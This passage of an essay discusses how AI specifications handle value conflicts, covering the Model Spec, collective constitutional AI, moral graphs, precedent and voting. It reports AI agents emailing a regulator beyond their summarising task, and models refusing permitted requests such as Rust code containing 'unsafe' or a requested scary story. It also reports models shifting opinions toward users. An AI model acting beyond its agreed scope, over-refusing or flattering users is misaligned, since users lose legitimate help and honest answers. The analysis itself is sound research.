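The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. The agents' task covered only summarising and logging, which left open what to do about a crime. Keluskar and colleagues expect that an organisation would want the agent to tell its internal ethics committee. If a company put this in the instructions, an agent that had emailed a regulator only because it had no other guidance might stop. The benchmark didn't include such an instruction, so it can't show how many of the emails came from unclear instructions and how many from an agent putting public welfare first.

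In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule to the Model Spec that an agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user, like a consultant working under a contract. A related principle, that agents should limit and disclose the side effects of their actions, was originally at root level. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved it to user level in the October 2026 version, so users can now explicitly override it.

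Clear instructions would make the agent more predictable, which is what Keluskar and colleagues mainly want, but would not resolve disagreements among the people involved. A manager may want the agent to tell only the ethics committee, while a patient about to receive the expired medicine would probably want it to tell the regulator. Even if both knew exactly what the documents contain and what the agent can do, they would still disagree about whom it should tell.

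### Missing context in preference data

Developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of replies. When these people, called annotators, disagree, they may have different values or may be imagining different situations. A principle often doesn't settle which reply is better. Maarten Buyl and others, cited by He et al., point out that annotators have discretion in deciding which reply fits a principle better. They may use this discretion arbitrarily, and models may fail to learn it.

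Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether her essay is good enough, and 100 annotators split evenly between a blunt reply and a gentle one. If they learn that the deadline is a week away, 90 choose the blunt reply. If they learn that she has already handed the essay in, 90 choose the gentle one. Either detail lowers the chance that two randomly chosen annotators disagree from 50% to 18%, so missing context accounts for almost two-thirds of the original disagreement. The rest might come from other missing details, such as how confident the student is, or from different views about honesty.

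A developer can't tell these explanations apart using a dataset that records only the original 50-to-50 split. The developer might conclude that people are evenly divided about honesty and train the model to give a reply halfway between blunt and gentle, which could be wrong for both students. To find out, the developer would have to ask the annotators what they were imagining, as Kennedy did with questions about political violence, or show them the same replies with the details filled in.

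The model may lack the same information when someone uses it. OpenAI notes that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or what they will do with an answer. According to Newsroom America, a new part of the October 2026 Spec, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to interpret what people want. If the student mentioned her deadline yesterday, the model may not need a general policy on blunt feedback, because it can apply a narrower one that most annotators would share.

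### Agreement among models and agreement among people

Most of the evidence on specs comes from models judging other models, and models can agree when people don't. In the stress test, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke the Spec, which told models to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion and gave the example of helping someone start a tobacco company. Although the models' low disagreement score would suggest an easy case, people argue about this kind of request. Some would say intellectual freedom covers the essay, and others that it doesn't extend to dangerous medical falsehoods.

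Models can also disagree when people would not. Some of the larger models refused to write code in the programming language Rust because the request included the word "unsafe", which names a standard feature of the language, while the smaller models wrote it. Programmers would have no value conflict about this request, and a spec would not need rewording to reconcile them.

The rewritten property rule in He and colleagues' study shows how agreement among models could be misleading. When "respect" was changed to "not infringe upon", entropy fell to 0.096. A libertarian and a socialist could probably agree just as easily that a muffin recipe infringes nobody's property rights. They could well disagree about a reply that recommends a wealth tax or tells tenants how to organise a rent strike, whichever version of the rule they used. A random sample of chatbot conversations contains many more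 requests like the one for a recipe. To test whether the rewriting helps people, researchers would have to recruit participants who disagree about property and have them apply both versions to the replies about taxes and rent.

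## Ways to resolve conflicts in a pluralistic AI specification

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a model's principles by proposing rules for a chatbot and voting on each other's proposals. One proposal was that "AI should be accepting of all races, ages, religions, sexual orientations". Another was that "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He et al. cite these as an example of rules that openly conflict.

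Read literally, the proposals have different scopes, since one covers how a model treats people and the other covers how a company trains it. A company could keep DEI material out of its training data and still produce a model that respects everyone. But in constitutional AI, the company trains the model on the principles in its constitution. If accepting people of all races is a DEI principle, including it in the constitution breaks the rule against training on DEI material.

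Whether the proposals conflict therefore depends on what "DEI" means. Suppose Ruth made the proposal about acceptance and Tom made the one about DEI. If Tom objects only to favouring some groups to make up for past injustice, he can support Ruth's proposal too. They would agree that a chatbot should answer a Muslim and an atheist with equal respect and never insult anyone's race.

Ruth and Tom might still disagree about a job advert. The manager of an engineering firm whose 12 engineers are all white asks a chatbot to write the advert and doesn't mention diversity. Ruth wants the chatbot to add a line encouraging people from ethnic minorities to apply, and Tom wants it to leave the line out. They agree that the line is legal and would attract a few more good applicants. But they have a boundary dispute about acceptance, because Ruth thinks accepting people includes telling them they are welcome,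 while Tom thinks it means judging them only on their work.

Anthropic dropped the DEI proposal because too few people agreed with it, and kept a version of the proposal about acceptance. This settled what went into the document but left open what a chatbot should do about the advert.

### Adding conditions to a principle

One way to resolve a conflict between principles is Richardson's method of specification. A developer would find a request on which the principles require different replies, ask the supporters of each principle what it is for, and add a clause that fits their answer.

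The constitution that came out of the 2023 exercise would have benefited from such clauses. One of its 75 principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the model trained on this constitution refused when they asked it for a very scary story about death, while a model trained on Anthropic's own principles told one. The people who voted for the principle probably didn't want chatbots to frighten users, and few of them would object to a horror story that someone had asked for. Adding "unless the user wants to be scared" would fix the problem.

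The advert is harder. Tom could add that a chatbot should accept everyone but not promote measures for particular groups unless the user asks. Ruth could add that it should help everyone feel welcome to apply. Both clauses fit the original principle, and each settles the case in favour of the person who wrote it. In one study, He and colleagues found that rewording rules made an AI judge interpret them more consistently, but Tom could still find a clear clause unacceptable.

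He and colleagues also discuss a rule by which courts give effect to neither of two provisions that truly contradict each other. They suggest that a similar rule could help developers flag contradictory proposals from the public. Discarding both proposals would be a poor result for Ruth and Tom, who agree about most of what acceptance requires, so developers should look for a clause first.

Furlan's worry that clauses would multiply applies here too. A constitution with 75 principles has 2,775 pairs that could conflict. If one pair in 20 needed a clause, it would need about 139 clauses.

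Developers can reduce the number of clauses by making them more general. For example, "let the user decide what goes into a document they have requested" would allow both the horror story and a villain's threats in a novel. It would also keep Ruth's line out of the advert, which she might discover only after accepting the clause with horror stories in mind. General clauses are easier to manage, but people are more likely to agree to them while thinking of different cases.

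### Collecting values for particular situations

Another approach starts from situations instead of principles. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that people often disagree about values because they live in different circumstances, such as in a city or a small town, and that averaging their answers loses this information. They propose a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. They built one with 500 Americans, as follows:

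1. Each participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it answers. If the participant offers a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 might ask what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when they lived by that value.
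3. GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card", which lists what to pay attention to. The card leaves out purely practical criteria. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy would go on the card.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who replace one value with another in a particular situation. Participants say whether the person in the story has become wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one.
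5. An algorithm called PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, picks the leading values for each situation. A value does well if arrows lead to it from other values that do well.

The process typically took 15 minutes and produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows. About 97% of participants finished with a values card, including people who had started with slogans, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked highest.

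Participants were also just as likely to choose a card written for a different question (38.3% of the time) as one written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could also mean that many cards were too general to suit one question better than another.

The researchers report that most of the apparent conflicts disappeared because someone had offered a slogan rather than a value. In other cases, participants had different contexts in mind, or they agreed on a further value that balanced the original two. The researchers left about 4% of the conflicts unresolved.

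The study does not show that 96% of value conflicts are illusory, because a majority was enough to create an arrow and many participants may have disagreed with it. The interview also changes the question. "Abortion is murder" is a claim about whether abortion is wrong, but one card from the study is about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Two people could both endorse that card and still disagree about whether the chatbot should help her find a clinic.

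For the advert, GPT-4 would ask Tom what he pays attention to when hiring. He might say that he looks at each applicant's work and ignores everything else. Ruth might say that she notices who has decided not to apply, and why. Most people might then agree that it is wiser to describe the job so that every capable person can see they would have a fair chance. The chatbot could cut requirements that the job doesn't need and explain how the firm will judge applications. Ruth and Tom might both like this advert better than the ones they had in mind, without either having to win the argument about DEI. But they would disagree again if the manager asked whether to add Ruth's line.

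The method also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the stories. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change of values looked like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. An equally persuasive story might convince people that someone had become wiser by changing their values in the opposite direction. Researchers could test this by showing one version to half the participants and the reverse version to the other half.

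*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which the study's three researchers later wrote with a much larger group, extends the aim of alignment from AI models to institutions.

### Deciding by precedent

Courts in countries like the United States don't rely only on the wording of laws. They also follow earlier rulings, which makes their decisions more predictable and limits how freely each judge can interpret a rule. Klingefjord and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang to supplement an AI constitution with directions for specific cases in a similar way. In outline, a developer would:

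1. Collect fully described requests, each with several possible replies.
2. Have people judge the replies and give their reasons.
3. Have the model look for the most similar cases when it gets a new request.
4. Have it follow the earlier judgement unless the new case differs in a way that matters.
5. Send cases with no good match back to people, and add their judgements to the collection.

OpenAI has tried something close to steps 1 and 2, though it used the judgements to revise its rules rather than as precedents. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a project with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then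 ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of replies, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The figure may be slightly inflated, because OpenAI had trained the model on human preference data, so it may have predicted people's preferences instead of applying the Spec.

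OpenAI divided the proposed changes into two kinds. A "clarification" was for cases where what participants wanted already fit the Spec's principles, but the wording allowed another reading. A "change of principle" was for cases where they wanted something the principles ruled out. This is close to the difference between a dispute about scope and a conflict of values.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the project, reports that OpenAI accepted a clause allowing political content meant for a broad audience, but didn't accept proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants judging one reply at a time could easily miss, such as mass political manipulation. Those risks are a good reason for caution, but weighing them in this way left the final decision to the company.

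The same judgement about a case can fit more than one rule. If most participants preferred Tom's plain advert, they might think that a chatbot shouldn't add things nobody asked for, or that it shouldn't promote diversity at all. A case where the manager asks for a line about diversity could separate these views, because only people who hold the first would want the chatbot to write it. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so it can't be sure that it understood them.

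Precedents can still make people more consistent. Suppose a nursery school where all the staff are women wants a job advert. If Ruth would encourage minorities to apply to the engineering firm but wouldn't encourage men to apply to the nursery, she needs to explain the difference. So does Tom if he would allow only the line encouraging men. But a precedent can't settle the original case, because someone has to judge it first. Klingefjord and colleagues object that case-based methods require developers to decide in advance who counts as an expert. For the engineering firm's advert, the choice between a panel of employment lawyers, diversity officers or unsuccessful applicants could easily decide the result.

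### When the situation is new

Both clauses and precedents come from situations somebody has already thought of. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed statement of values will eventually fail, partly because AI systems change the world they operate in. For example, "consent" used to mean that a user had approved an action, but if a user approves because an assistant has spent months building their trust, approval may no longer be enough.

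In the 2023 exercise, Huang and colleagues removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no way of doing so. Today's agents can send emails, so developers have to decide whether to have them report crimes. Ruth's principle has a similar problem, because a chatbot can be accepting of everyone it talks to, but an agent that sorts 500 applications for one job has to reject 499 people. Ruth and Tom would both need to work out what acceptance means in that case.

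Spizzirri objects to "closed" specifications, meaning those that people stop revising in response to what happens, rather than to all written rules. Spizzirri also accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for tools with a limited task and outside monitoring.

Developers can reply that their specifications can be revised. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an evolving document and a process for changing individual parts of it. This is a good answer as long as the revisions keep up, but a model may meet a new kind of case thousands of times before anyone updates the rules. It therefore also needs instructions for cases the rules don't cover, such as asking the user or choosing an action it can undo.

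Spizzirri would prefer systems whose values develop through continuing interaction with people. But this could make conflicts between people harder to resolve. Ruth and Tom can read a clause about job adverts, see which of them it favours and object to it. If a model's values developed from millions of conversations, the two might never find out which of them it favoured, or why.

### Leaving the choice to users, a vote or a default

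When people still disagree after all this, a developer can ask who should decide instead of what the right answer is. A procedure might go like this:

1. Set limits that nobody can change, for instance against helping the manager break discrimination law.
2. Within those limits, let users choose if the choice mainly affects them.
3. If many people have to live with one answer, hold a vote.
4. Choose a default for users who express no preference, and tell them how to change it.

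OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. It doubts that any one set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, and suggests that it could eventually define several defaults that reflect different values. Its 2025 project updated only one set of defaults and focused on preferences that participants shared. The company says it left their disagreements for future research.

The chatbot could leave the line out of the advert, mention that it can add one, and let the manager decide. Ruth and Tom might both accept this, even though they would make different choices as managers. Participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents similarly wanted agents to ask before making a payment.

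Anthropic's exercise shows how a vote can work. The organisers used software called Polis, which sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. They then gave each proposal a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A proposal needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution, which meant about 85% support in each group if support was equal. Suppose group A has 80% of the participants, and a proposal is supported by 95% of group A but only 60% of group B. Overall support is 88%, but the score is 0.57, so the proposal fails. The formula therefore stops a large group from imposing its principles on a small one.

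The resulting constitution was usable. The model trained on it showed less bias than the model trained on Anthropic's own principles in all nine areas of a social stereotype test, and it did equally well at language and maths. Huang and colleagues also found that most proposals divided people very little. But many were very general. Klingefjord and colleagues cite one principle that passed, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", as an example of how vague such principles can be.

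The vote also left the hardest questions unresolved. One proposal put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution had no rule about which comes first. A model trained on it still has to respond when a user's request brings the two into conflict.

A vote on specific replies might work better. Suppose people choose between a plain advert, a plain advert with an offer to add Ruth's line, and an advert that includes the line. If 40% prefer the plain advert, 40% want the line and 20% prefer the offer, no option has a majority. But if everyone else ranks the offer second, it beats each of the other options by 60% to 40% in a head-to-head vote.

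### Who writes the question

Voting still leaves power with the people who organise the vote. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* lists many of the choices the organisers made in one such exercise. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. They wrote 21 sample proposals to show participants what a rule could look like. Moderation and the removal of duplicates reduced 1,127 submissions to 275 proposals. The organisers deserve credit for publishing these choices, which few participants would otherwise have known about.

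Participants voted on statements such as "AI should be accepting", which both the plain advert and Ruth's version could satisfy. To train the model, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two replies. This seemingly technical choice could have decided Ruth and Tom's dispute. The final instruction is to choose the reply that is "most understanding, accepting" and that encourages acceptance of all types of people. A judge model following it would probably pick the advert with Ruth's line, so a vote by Tom for the original statement could have counted against his own side.

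Another principle in the same constitution calls for the reply that is as unbiased and objective as possible, which might favour Tom's advert. The training method picks principles at random, so the model might learn to add the line only sometimes. Dropping the DEI proposal removed Tom's words from the constitution but did not resolve the conflict.

Letting users choose has a different problem. The manager's advert also affects the people who might apply, and they don't get to choose the chatbot's settings. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should always ask whom a system is aligned for and what is given up to align it. LaCroix expects conflicts of values and imbalances of power to grow as models become more general and reach more people.

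Conflicts over a rule become more likely as more people use an AI system. If 95% of people accept a rule, the chance that ten randomly chosen people all accept it is about 60%, and for 100 people it is about 0.6%. But some of the new conflicts will come from mismatched scopes, because wider use brings in more kinds of situation. An engineering firm and a nursery can have different rules without anyone giving up a value. Different rules help much less when the people who disagree have to live with the same advert.

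LaCroix concludes that alignment needs permanent institutions through which the people affected can challenge decisions. For the advert, that might mean consulting job seekers about the default and publishing how often managers change it. Such institutions would give whichever of Ruth and Tom lost a way to reopen the question, though they wouldn't make the two agree.

### When agreement is only on the surface

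A chatbot that adapts to every user can also make a disagreement seem to disappear. If Ruth asks whether adverts should encourage minorities to apply, it may say yes, then say no to Tom because the way he asks reveals his opinion. Both would be satisfied, and neither would learn that the other has reasons worth hearing.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that methods for representing many values overlook this problem. Across all its users, a model may express a wide range of opinions, while each user mostly hears their own. They recommend three habits for a model:

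- It should make clear when a view is only one of several reasonable ones.
- It should point out conflicts between values instead of smoothing them over.
- It should change its position only for a reason, and not because the user is annoyed.

Suppose the chatbot has told the manager that the line would probably help. The chatbot has a reason to reconsider if the manager replies that earlier applicants found a similar line patronising, but not if the manager just repeats that the line is a bad idea. Even then, it should write the advert as the manager wants.

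In a small test (198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o), both models tended to move towards the user's opinion on disputed questions and scored poorly on having good reasons for the change. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as a good reason, and that developers still need ways to combine many people's preferences.

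Their advice applies to specifications as well as conversations. A developer that settles the advert question by a vote of 60% to 40% could publish the figures and the best argument for the losing side next to the rule. Readers would then know that the rule was decided without a consensus.

### Four answers to the same request

The methods would lead the chatbot to treat the manager's request differently.

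| Method | What the chatbot does | What Ruth and Tom could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding conditions | Includes or omits the line, depending on the clause | Whose clause to adopt |
| Moral graph | Rewrites the advert so that any capable person can see they have a fair chance | Whether to add the line as well |
| Precedent | Follows the judgement in the most similar case | Who should judge the original case, and what counts as similar |
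| User choice with a default | Omits the line and offers to add it | Whether the manager should decide for the applicants |

Adding conditions works best when people have different cases in mind, as with the scary story, because hardly anyone loses anything. The moral graph is more useful when a new option might satisfy both sides. In the advert case, it produced the only answer that Ruth and Tom might each prefer to their own, though an invented example can't show how often such answers exist. Precedents are good for keeping later decisions consistent once somebody has settled a case.

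Only the procedures produce an answer without Ruth and Tom having to agree about acceptance. A vote or a default can do this without finding the correct balance between values such as liberty and equality. Spizzirri, who accepts Berlin's pluralism, would say that no procedure can find that balance. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles for AI that people widely consider fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory. The chatbot has to either include the line or leave it out, and Tom can accept a fair way of deciding even when he thinks the decision is wrong.
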